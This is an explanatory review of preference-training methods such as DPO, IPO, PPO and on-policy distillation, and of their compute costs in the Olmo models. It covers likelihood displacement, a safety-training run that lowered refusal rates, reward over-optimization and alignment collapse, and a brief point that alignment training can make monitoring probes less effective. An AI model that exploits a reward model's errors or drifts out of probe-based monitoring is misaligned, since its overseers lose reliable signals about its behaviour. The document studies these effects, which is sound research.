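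Suppose each vector has two numbers, and the first measures how negative the word is. Half a step in the direction (2, 1) − (3, −1) = (−1, 2) has these effects.

| Token | Vector | Change in score | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | (2, 1) | 0 | 85% | 53% |
| Never | (3, −1) | −2.5 | 5% | 0.3% |
| Yes | (−2, 1) | +2 | 10% | 46% |

The loss has fallen because "No" is now about 200 times as likely as "Never", up from 17 times. But "Never" is more negative than "No", so training the model away from "Never" also moves it towards "Yes".

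For longer responses, similarity between the model's internal representations of the two responses matters too. Let H_w be the sum of these representations over the tokens of the chosen response and H_l the same sum for the rejected one. Razin and colleagues measure similarity with the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score,

⟨H_w, H_l⟩ − ‖H_w‖²,

where the first term is an inner product and the second is the squared length of H_w. Computing it takes one pass of the model over the dataset, without training.

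The researchers tested the score by training models on groups of 512 pairs with different CHES scores. On the UltraFeedback dataset, the higher a group's score, the more the log-probability of the chosen responses fell, and in the lowest-scoring group it rose. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict displacement.

### Training that reduced refusals

Displacement did clear damage when Razin and colleagues used DPO for safety training. They started with Gemma 2B IT and Llama 3 8B Instruct, which already refused most unsafe requests. Each model wrote two responses to every prompt in SORRY-Bench, a set of unsafe requests, and a judge model labeled whether each response was a refusal. Refusals ranked above other responses, and a reward model ranked pairs with the same label.

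After DPO training, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama, with similar drops on held-out prompts. In more than 70% of the preference pairs, both responses were refusals. Training made the rejected refusal less likely, but it also made the chosen one less likely because the two were similar. Some of the lost probability went to harmful answers. The refusal rate also fell when the model was trained only on pairs of two refusals or only on pairs of two harmful answers.

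The researchers tried three remedies:

- **Filtering similar pairs.** They kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest CHES scores, adjusted for length. This prevented the fall and raised refusal rates above their starting level.
- **An added likelihood term.** They added an SFT loss on the chosen response, which penalizes any fall in its probability. With a weight of 0.1, log-ratios of −1 and −6 would cost 0.3 more than +2 and −3. This also prevented the fall, but it raised refusal rates less than filtering did.
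- **More varied pairs.** They used human-labeled responses from a range of models. The chosen responses then became more likely, and refusal rates did not fall.

Filtering worked only when it removed most of the pairs. Keeping up to 15% of them gave similar results, but refusals fell again when more were kept.

Removing similar pairs can also make a model less helpful, as it did in Xu and colleagues' SafeRLHF experiments when they removed pairs of two safe responses. Two safe responses may differ greatly in usefulness, and removing the pair discards that information. A refusal rate does not measure the resulting loss of helpfulness.

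PPO has some protection against this failure. If the policy starts to comply with unsafe requests, its harmful answers appear in the next samples, and a good reward model scores them low. Offline DPO has no such check. PPO's protection depends on the reward model, though, and one trained almost entirely on pairs of refusals might not score a harmful answer below a refusal.

### Over-optimization without a reward model

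In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that DPO over-optimizes even though it has no separate reward model whose errors a policy could exploit. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. For each size they used seven values of β and three losses: DPO, IPO and SLiC, which stops widening the gap between log-ratios once it reaches a set margin. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

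With all three losses, the win rate rose as the policy moved away from the reference model and then fell. The curve had nearly the same shape as in reinforcement learning. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, had measured over-optimization by letting one fixed reward model play the part of human judges and training a second, imperfect one on its labels. For reinforcement learning, the true reward followed

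R(d) = d · (a − b · log d), where d = √KL( π ‖ π_ref ).

The constants a and b depend on the size of the reward model and its dataset. R rises until log d equals a/b − 1, then falls. Rafailov and colleagues fitted this formula to their win rates, with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. A quadratic curve in d fitted about as well, so the results are stronger evidence for the rise and fall than for this exact formula.

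Smaller models did worse. The 1-billion-parameter model moved further from the reference model at the same β and began to over-optimize almost immediately. Among models of the same size, neither the loss nor the accuracy of the implicit reward predicted the win rate.

Early stopping would have helped many runs. Most 6.9-billion-parameter models with a loose constraint did best within the first quarter of an epoch and then declined. Stopping there would also have saved three-quarters of the training compute, though finding the best point would still require judging responses during training.

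In DPO, the policy can drift towards responses outside the data, as in the three-response examples, rather than exploiting errors in a reward model as it does in PPO. Rafailov and colleagues tested this with a small neural network that built sequences from three possible actions per step. They fine-tuned it on the chosen sequence from a single preference pair, then trained it on the pair. DPO, IPO and SLiC all made both sequences in the pair less likely and moved substantial probability to other sequences.

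A fall in the chosen response's probability is not always harmful, however. Developers often fine-tune the reference model on the chosen responses, which then resemble its own samples. Over such samples, the average log-ratio is

E[ log( π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ] = −KL( π_ref ‖ π_θ ).

This value starts at zero and can never be positive, so the average has to fall as the policy changes. In the summarization experiments, win rates rose at first as the average fell, and dropped only later, so some displacement occurs even while summaries are improving. The refusal experiment turned out differently because the probability went to harmful answers.

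### IPO and near-certain preferences

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) explains why DPO's β may fail to keep the policy close to the reference model. In the Bradley-Terry model, if a share q of people prefer response y to response y′, their rewards differ by log(q / (1 − q)). Raising q from 50% to 60% adds about 0.4 to the difference, and so does raising it from 95% to 96.6%. If q is 100%, the difference is infinite, and the optimal policy gives y′ a probability of zero, whatever the value of β.

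A preference can look certain simply because few people have labeled the pair. If 80% of people prefer y, three labelers will all choose it about 51% of the time.

RLHF has the same optimum as DPO, so in theory it shares the problem. In practice, the reward model's scores stay finite, and developers often regularize it to keep them moderate, so the KL penalty can still limit how far the policy moves from the reference model. DPO doesn't train a separate reward model, so it loses this protection.

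Azar and colleagues propose identity preference optimization (IPO), which replaces the reward with the average probability that people prefer y to another response from the source of the data. This probability lies between 0 and 1, so the KL penalty always matters. The loss is the squared difference between h, the log-ratio of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, and a target of 1 / (2β). Tang and colleagues use the same formula in their experiments, except that their β is the inverse of this one.

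If the reference model assigns equal probability to two responses to a prompt, and everyone prefers the first, DPO's optimal policy gives the first response a probability of 100% at any β. IPO's optimal policy gives it 62% when β is 1 and 99.3% when β is 0.1.

With β at 0.1, IPO's target for h is 5, which is exactly the difference between the log-ratios of +2 and −3. If further training raised h to 8, DPO's loss would fall from 0.47 to 0.37, but IPO's would rise from 0 to 9, and minimizing it would move h back toward 5.

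Log-ratios of −1 and −6 also meet the target, so IPO does not prevent likelihood displacement. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) notes more generally that IPO, like DPO, restricts the ratio between the probabilities of two responses, not each probability on its own.

Using a single target for all pairs also has drawbacks. According to *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025), a single target weakens the training signal from pairs with a clear winner and strengthens the signal from close ones. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) notes that IPO adds its target to the reference model's preference. If the reference model favors the rejected response by 8 in log-probability and the target is 5, IPO's loss reaches zero while the policy still favors that response by 3.

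Azar and colleagues tested IPO only on small artificial problems. In the Pythia experiments, IPO stayed closer to the reference model than DPO did at the same β and over-optimized less. On the model with 6.9 billion parameters, it showed little or no over-optimization. This does not necessarily produce a better final model, though, since IPO and DPO scored almost the same on Arena-Hard when Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned both.

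### Longer responses

People prefer longer responses slightly more often, and preference training can turn this into a large increase in length. Park, Rafailov and colleagues measured this effect with Pythia 2.8B in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024). Chosen responses averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7 in the HH dataset, compared with 37.9 and 35.2 in the Reddit summarization data. The DPO models wrote responses about twice as long as those in the data, and a smaller β made them even longer.

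Park and colleagues subtract a penalty of α per token from the reward and repeat DPO's derivation. This adds α · ( |y_w| − |y_l| ) to the expression inside σ. The following example shows the effect on a pair with a margin of 0.5 when α is 0.01.

| Chosen response | Rejected response | Adjusted margin | Weight of the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 100 tokens | 0.5 | 0.38 |
| 100 tokens | 50 tokens | 1.0 | 0.27 |
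| 50 tokens | 100 tokens | 0 | 0.50 |

The model therefore learns less from a pair if the chosen response is longer, and more if it is shorter.

The penalty brought response lengths close to the SFT model's. Win rates judged by GPT-4 rose slightly on HH and fell slightly on the summaries, but neither change was statistically significant. But at equal length, the penalized models' win rates were higher by close to 20% on HH and 15% on the summaries. These tests used 256 prompts per task and measured general response quality, not safety.

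Penalizing length did not prevent over-optimization. When Rafailov and colleagues added the same penalty, the win rate still rose and then fell, and the decline may have been worse. They also found that length explained more of the implicit reward in small models and under tight KL constraints. They hypothesize that a model with little room to change relies on simple features such as length.

Other remedies change how the loss counts tokens. SimPO, for example, averages over them. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reports that its method shortened responses by 10% to 40% and improved benchmark results, especially in reasoning.

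PPO has the same problem. Park and colleagues note that models trained with RLHF also write much longer responses, and that the increase is far larger than the length difference in the preference data. Both kinds of training amplify a bias that is already in the data.

Disagreement among labelers is another problem in the data. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* explains that standard DPO assumes everyone has the same preferences, so it tends to favor the majority's. A single reward model trained on the same labels has the same limitation.

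### How far fresh samples help

Online training collects new responses from the policy, so the judge can reject whatever the policy has begun to write. It still over-optimized in Tang and colleagues' experiments when it ran too long.

Using a model's own responses is not enough if the developer collects them only once. The pairs in the refusal experiment came from the models, but were collected before training, so they did not include the harmful answers that emerged during it. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, collecting responses repeatedly made DPO as safe as PPO, though still much less helpful.

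A developer can also retrain the reward model on the new responses. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, show that in some conditions this reinforces the reward model's errors. The policy finds responses that the reward model overrates and writes more of them, and these then make up much of the next training set. In the researchers' small-scale tests, retraining was especially likely to reinforce errors when the reward model was too simple to represent what people wanted.

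Gauthier and colleagues call the result alignment collapse and attribute it to standard methods such as PPO and REINFORCE, which treat the reward model as fixed. They add a penalty based on how the policy's responses would change the reward model at the next retraining, and report that it prevented the collapse in artificial tasks and with Llama 3.2 1B. The study concerns reinforcement learning, so reward exploitation with fresh data is not unique to DPO.

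### Surface patterns and internal changes

A model can fit its preference data by learning a shortcut, such as a feature that happens to accompany good responses. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) compared SFT, DPO and KTO on synthetic training data with such features planted in either 10% or 90% of the examples. Models often, but not always, did worse at 90%. DPO and KTO held up relatively well in mathematics, so preference training does not always learn only the shortcut. No method was the most robust on every task, since SFT did better on complex tasks that required information from a long context.

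In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, Sinha, Garg and colleagues (June 2026) studied how six alignment methods change models internally. They trained each of three instruction-tuned models with LoRA on versions of UltraFeedback.

The researchers used linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to identify the chosen response in each pair from the model's internal representations. If a probe is more accurate after the model is trained, the model represents the preference in a form that is easier to read. The table compares the probe results with average MT-Bench scores, for which GPT-5.4-mini judged 80 turns of conversation per model.

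| Training | SmolLM3 3B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 4B | How well probes separate the pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.84 | 6.33 | 7.35 | – |
| PPO | 4.94 | 6.23 | 7.37 | Little change |
| GRPO | 4.69 | 6.36 | 7.35 | Better |
| DPO | 4.70 | 6.45 | 7.39 | Worse on Llama and Qwen |
| SimPO | 4.59 | 6.62 | 7.33 | Little change |
| KTO | 4.70 | 6.31 | 7.28 | Better |
| ORPO | 4.70 | 2.12 | 5.41 | Worse on Llama and Qwen |

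Every method except ORPO left the scores within 0.3 points of the starting model's, but the methods had different internal effects. To see what had changed, Sinha and colleagues trained another network to find features common to each model's original and trained versions. Every method preserved most of the original features. DPO rotated the directions of many of them, while ORPO weakened them. The same method could affect different models differently.

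DPO slightly raised the scores of both models in which the probes did worse, so worse separation did not mean worse behavior. ORPO did well in Gorbatovski and colleagues' tuned comparison, so its collapse on Llama looks more like a failed training run than a typical result.

Sinha and colleagues suggest that DPO and ORPO disturb the representations because they treat each pair as a classification problem, while PPO, GRPO and SimPO improve the policy step by step. That explanation is doubtful for SimPO, which also trains on fixed pairs with a classification loss. The study did not alter individual features and measure the effect on behavior, so it cannot show that any of the changes in the representations made a model answer better or worse. The researchers also caution that the patterns may not hold in much larger models.

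Sinha and colleagues cite a 2024 case study in which DPO made toxicity harder for probes to detect in a model's early layers but shifted the signal to later ones. They also cite work in which reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards made such probes less effective even though the model's behavior appeared to improve. A developer who uses probes to monitor a model may therefore need to retrain them after each round of alignment training.

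## What DPO and reinforcement learning cost in the Olmo models

Developers can use DPO and reinforcement learning one after the other, as the Allen Institute for AI does with its Olmo language models. The institute publishes the models' training data, code and logs, along with some of the costs, so readers can compare the two methods within one project. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the third generation of models, which have 7 or 32 billion parameters.

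### The order of the stages

Olmo 3 has two main versions. Think writes out its reasoning before answering, while Instruct answers directly. Both go through SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

The SFT stage trains Think to imitate examples with long reasoning, and Instruct's SFT data includes examples of calling outside software. The DPO stage is meant to improve Think's reasoning beyond what SFT can achieve and prepare it for reinforcement learning. Instruct's preference pairs include multi-turn conversations, and the developers adjusted response lengths in the data to encourage short replies.

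Ettinger and colleagues extended the reinforcement learning stage to programming and general chat, which the Olmo 2 version did not cover. Some of the new prompts have no answer that a program can verify, so "verifiable rewards" no longer describes the whole stage. Software improvements made this training about four times as fast.

It makes sense to put reinforcement learning last, because GRPO gets no training signal from a group of responses that are all wrong. A model that has been through SFT and DPO should solve more of the problems and waste fewer samples. However, the earlier stages aren't strictly necessary. For research, the institute also released Olmo 3 RL-Zero, which applies reinforcement learning directly to the 7-billion-parameter pretrained model.

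Ettinger and colleagues report that Think's performance improved at each stage. But a model's score after one stage can be a poor guide to how well it will do after the next. In *Research in the Wild*, a talk about bringing academic research into Olmo 3, Geng and Lambert (2026) describe two SFT models, the weaker of which became much stronger than the other after DPO. Choosing the SFT model with the better scores would have led to a worse final model.

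### Preference pairs from weak models

Olmo 3's preference data draws on the delta learning hypothesis, the idea that the difference in quality between two responses matters more than the quality of the better one. Geng and Lambert describe a test on Tülu 3 8B, which solved 76.0% of a set of school mathematics problems. The training responses came from two smaller Llama 3 models, one with 3 billion parameters that solved 75.7% of the problems and one with 1 billion that solved 44.4%.

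| Further training of Tülu 3 8B | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None | 76.0% |
| SFT on the 3-billion-parameter model's responses | 70.3% |
| SFT on the 1-billion-parameter model's responses | 46.4% |
| DPO, with the larger model's responses as chosen and the smaller model's as rejected | 81.5% |

Training Tülu 3 to imitate either model made it worse, but it improved when trained on the contrast between their responses. DPO's loss depends only on the difference between the two responses, so weaknesses they share may have little effect on the update.

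Applying the hypothesis also makes preference data simpler to produce. Tülu 3's original recipe collected responses from 22 strong models and had GPT-4o rate them. Geng and Lambert's alternative uses two small Qwen 2.5 models, with 3 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, and always marks the larger model's response as chosen, so it needs no judge.

Olmo 3 combines the two approaches. Its developers added responses from weak models to the pool that the judge rates and used the worst response as the rejected one. They also used pairs based on model size alone. The wide gap in quality may help avoid the likelihood displacement that Razin and colleagues found with very similar responses, though Geng and Lambert do not test this. A drawback is that the responses come from other models, whereas DPO assumes they come from the reference model.

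The data caused problems that did not show up in benchmark scores. Geng and Lambert mention models that introduced themselves as ChatGPT, DeepSeek or Qwen, and models that did better on hallucination tests but seemed to hallucinate more in use. DPO has a simple loss, but there were also problems with it at larger scale, and fixing them required changes to how the GPUs communicated and how the software divided the model among them.

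### The costs of Olmo 3 Think 32B

Training the first version of Think 32B took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 H100 GPUs. Ettinger and colleagues estimate that this cost $2.75 million, assuming $2 per GPU-hour. Pretraining and related stages took about 47 of those days, and SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning took the other nine. The institute later continued the best reinforcement learning run to produce Olmo 3.1 Think. The table converts the published times into GPU-hours.

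| Stage | Time and hardware | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 9.5 days on 512 GPUs, then 35 days on 1,024 | 977,000 |
| Two further stages of base training | About 2.5 days on 1,024 GPUs | 61,000 |
| SFT, one run | 36 hours on 256 GPUs | 9,200 |
| DPO, one run | At most 18 hours on 64 GPUs | At most 1,150 |
| Reinforcement learning, first runs | About 5 days | GPU count not given |
| Reinforcement learning, extension to Olmo 3.1 | 21 days on 224 GPUs | 113,000 |

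Ettinger and colleagues report that a full sweep of DPO learning rates took about 18 hours, with 64 GPUs per job. They specify that four SFT learning rates ran in parallel, but they do not say how many DPO jobs there were or whether those ran at the same time. Either way, no single DPO job can have taken more than 18 hours, or 1,152 GPU-hours, so the extension used at least 98 times as much GPU time as one DPO run.

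The extension's ratio to the whole sweep is less certain. The sweep took 1,152 GPU-hours if its jobs ran one after another, and up to 18,432 if they ran in parallel, since the cluster had room for at most 16 at once. Either way, the extension used at least six times as many GPU-hours as the sweep. That total doesn't include the search for settings, because the extension continued a run whose settings the developers had already chosen.

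DPO should have taken less than a day, but problems with the cluster stretched it to several days. The first reinforcement learning runs lost at least one of their five days to instability. Evaluating checkpoints also took a larger share of the compute after pretraining, partly because reasoning models write long answers. SFT alone needed about 12 hours of evaluation, merging and checking after its 36 hours of training.

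Reinforcement learning now uses a larger share of total training compute than it did for InstructGPT, where it used less than 2% as much as pretraining. The Olmo 3.1 extension alone used about 11% as much GPU time as all the base training.

### Olmo 2: sampling and gradient updates

In *MSFT*, Koh, Jeon and colleagues (2026) estimate the computation for each stage of Olmo 2's training from its published data and training scripts. The 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions used PPO in the last stage, while the 32-billion-parameter version used GRPO. The table gives the estimates in units of 10^18 operations.

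| Stage | 7B | 13B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 30 | 55 | 124 |
| DPO | 19 | 36 | 128 |
| Reinforcement learning, sampling | 763 | 1,420 | 3,490 |
| Reinforcement learning, gradient updates | 72 | 133 | 327 |
| All four as a share of total training | 0.52% | 0.37% | 0.32% |

By this estimate, reinforcement learning took about 30 times as much computation as DPO for the largest model and 44 times as much for the smallest. Much of the difference comes from the amount of text. The largest model trained on about 756,000 responses (378,000 preference pairs) during DPO but generated 10 million responses during reinforcement learning.

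Koh and colleagues' division between sampling and gradient updates is doubtful. Their formula counts one sequence of 4,096 tokens per update, although each update covers a batch of 16 or 32 responses. If the 32-billion-parameter model trained once on every response, its figure for gradient updates should be 16 times as high, at about 5,200. Sampling would then make up 40% of the operations in reinforcement learning instead of 91%, and reinforcement learning would take 68 times as many operations as DPO instead of 30. In addition, half of the sampling figure comes from the reference model, which reads the responses but doesn't write them.

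Another assumption pushes the estimate the other way. Koh and colleagues assume that every prompt and response in reinforcement learning reached its maximum length, but they use measured average lengths for DPO. Their reinforcement learning figures are also about a third lower than their own formulas give. The estimate is therefore only precise enough to support a ratio in the tens.

### Paying for reasoning

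Most of this reinforcement learning trains the model to solve problems, not to give more helpful or harmless replies, so these ratios do not mean that reinforcement learning costs 30 or 98 times as much as DPO for the same alignment. The table shows Ettinger and colleagues' results for three models on mathematics (AIME), programming (LiveCodeBench) and chat (AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length).

| Model | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
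|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 2 Instruct 32B | 0.9 | 10.6 | 38.0 |
| Olmo 3.1 Think 32B | 78.1 | 83.3 | 69.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 13.4 | 49.9 | 81.9 |

Olmo 3.1 improved most on mathematics and programming. Reinforcement learning accounts for only part of this, since Olmo 3 also has new pretraining data and learns from long reasoning examples during SFT. Qwen 2.5 scored higher than Olmo 3.1 in chat but solved far fewer of the mathematics problems, so a model doesn't need strong reasoning to write replies that a judge likes.

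Hossain and Karmaker (2026) make a fairer comparison of compute in *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* by applying both methods to one task, in which a model reads two accounts of the same topic and extracts the statements on which they agree or conflict. They trained separate models with SFT, DPO and GRPO, using LoRA. The scores are for Qwen3 8B and combine how many correct statements the model finds with how many of its answers are correct. The GPU-hours are the paper's general estimates for three passes through the data.

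| Training | GPU-hours | Agreements | Conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, best prompt | – | 40.7 | 22.7 |
| SFT | 11 | 60.0 | 50.8 |
| DPO | 33 | 46.3 | 18.6 |
| GRPO | 160–320 | 55.6 | 39.5 |

GRPO used five to ten times as many GPU-hours as DPO and produced much better results. SFT did better than both with the fewest GPU-hours, because the dataset contains a correct answer for every example. DPO's pairs contrasted this answer with one from a weak model or an artificial error. Hossain and Karmaker suggest that a preference between whole responses gives little guidance when only a few extracted items are wrong. The ratio of GPU-hours can therefore be much smaller than in the Olmo models, and the method that uses less compute may not achieve the same result, although this isn't an alignment task either.

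### Reinforcement learning's share of laboratory compute

Leading companies now appear to use far more compute for this kind of training than the Olmo developers do. In a November talk, *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, Lambert (2026) presents estimates for Anthropic and OpenAI combined. Pretraining's share of their compute falls from 67% in early 2024 to 7% in late 2026, while the share for post-training and reinforcement learning rises from 5% to 55%, about eight times pretraining's share.

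The estimates come from the research firm SemiAnalysis, as reported by a news site, not from the companies, and those for the latest quarters are projections. They also combine reinforcement learning with all other post-training. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI divided its 2025 compute roughly evenly between research and development and serving users. This is broadly consistent with training taking a large share of compute, but it doesn't test the split between pretraining and post-training.

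Lambert says the cost is high because responses are longer and take more memory, language models often act as graders where no simple check exists, and some tasks last for hours. He shows figures from Microsoft AI for a million attempts in one day of a training run. The median attempt took 2 minutes for following instructions, 7 minutes for mathematics and science, and 93 minutes for software engineering, where the model typically took 249 turns. The instruction-following tasks, which are closest to what RLHF originally trained, are among the quickest.

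### On-policy distillation

Lambert describes the typical recipe of 2026 as training many specialist models and merging them into one. Developers start with a shared SFT model and use further SFT and reinforcement learning to train a specialist for each field, such as mathematics or programming. A single student model then learns from all the specialists through multi-teacher on-policy distillation. Lambert credits Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash with introducing this recipe and lists DeepSeek V4 and Nemotron 3 Ultra among its later users. He also includes the latest GPT models, though outsiders can't easily check this.

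*On-policy* means that the student learns from its own responses, as in PPO. The teacher reads each response and computes the probability it would have given to every token. *On-Policy Delta Distillation* (2026) describes the training as maximizing a reward for each token, which in the usual version is

R_t = log π_teacher(y_t | x, y_<t) − log π_student(y_t | x, y_<t).

If the student gives a token a probability of 20% and the teacher gives it 60%, the reward is +1.10. If the student gives it 40% and the teacher 10%, the reward is −1.39. Maximizing the average reward is the same as minimizing the KL divergence of the student from the teacher.

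The sign of each reward may matter more than its size. *Do We Really Need KL Divergence for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports comparable or better results when each token receives +1 if the teacher gives it a higher probability than the student does, and −1 if the teacher gives it a lower one.

Distillation needs no reward model, value model or groups of responses. Unlike GRPO, it can also penalize the token where a solution goes wrong. But the student must still generate fresh responses, and the teacher has to fit in memory. With 7 billion parameters each, the student and teacher need 126 GB by the earlier byte count, compared with 140 GB for GRPO with its reward and reference models.

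The computation per response is not much lower either. By the earlier count, generating a response takes 2 units, the teacher's pass takes 2 and the update takes 6, for a total of 10, compared with 12 for GRPO. A teacher twice the student's size would bring the total to 12. A large saving therefore requires fewer or shorter responses.

*Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026) found that shorter responses reduced training time in a related method that needs the same model passes. The student was Qwen3 4B, and the teacher was Qwen3 8B trained with GRPO. After an early phase, each training step took less time than in ordinary reinforcement learning because the student had picked up the teacher's more concise reasoning. But the student performed worse with a teacher trained to write even shorter answers, although the two teachers were about equally accurate.

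That result concerns the time per step, not the total time needed to reach a given quality. *OneReason Technical Report* (2026) claims that distillation is much more computationally efficient and stable than reinforcement learning with sparse rewards, partly because the student already has basic skills in every field and so behaves much like its teachers. *Rethinking Supervision Scaling in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) gives exact figures, but only compares two forms of distillation. With one 1.5-billion-parameter student and three teachers, varying how much of each response was used for training reduced the time per update to 60% of the time needed with full responses.

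The larger problem with the claimed savings is that somebody has to train the teacher. *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty* (2026) compared teachers that had been through additional reinforcement learning with teachers trained by the same recipe as the student. Teachers with the additional reinforcement learning improved the student even on problems they could not solve themselves, while the others were ineffective even on problems they always solved. Distillation therefore seems to pass on the effects of reinforcement learning, and cannot replace it altogether.

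The saving is clearest when several models share one teacher. *Reference-Free Post-Training of Open Large Language Models for Multilingual Machine Translation* (2026) describes training a 12-billion-parameter translation model and distilling it into smaller ones, without separate reinforcement learning for each size. The 4-billion-parameter student scored 90.82 on a measure of translation quality, against 90.91 for its comparison model. The 1-billion-parameter student was further behind, at 85.22 against 85.94.

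Developers may also choose distillation for reasons other than cost. *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026) describes a small model, built for phones and similar devices, that learned from four specialist models. Its developers wanted to avoid conflicts between fields in a joint reinforcement learning run, and they didn't want the result to depend on the order in which they trained the fields. A label on each training example determines which specialist acts as the teacher.

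### Where DPO remains in use

Olmo 3 is the best-documented recent open model that still has a DPO stage. Geng and Lambert report that SmolLM3's developers arrived at a similar way of building preference data. Lambert's outline of the specialist recipe, however, shows only SFT and reinforcement learning before distillation. A specialist's training could still include a DPO stage, since he says that step uses older recipes.

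Lambert also warns that full post-training at the level of leading companies is becoming unaffordable for most other groups, much as pretraining did by early 2023. At $2 per GPU-hour, the Olmo 3.1 extension would cost about $226,000, while one DPO run on the same 32-billion-parameter model would cost at most about $2,300.
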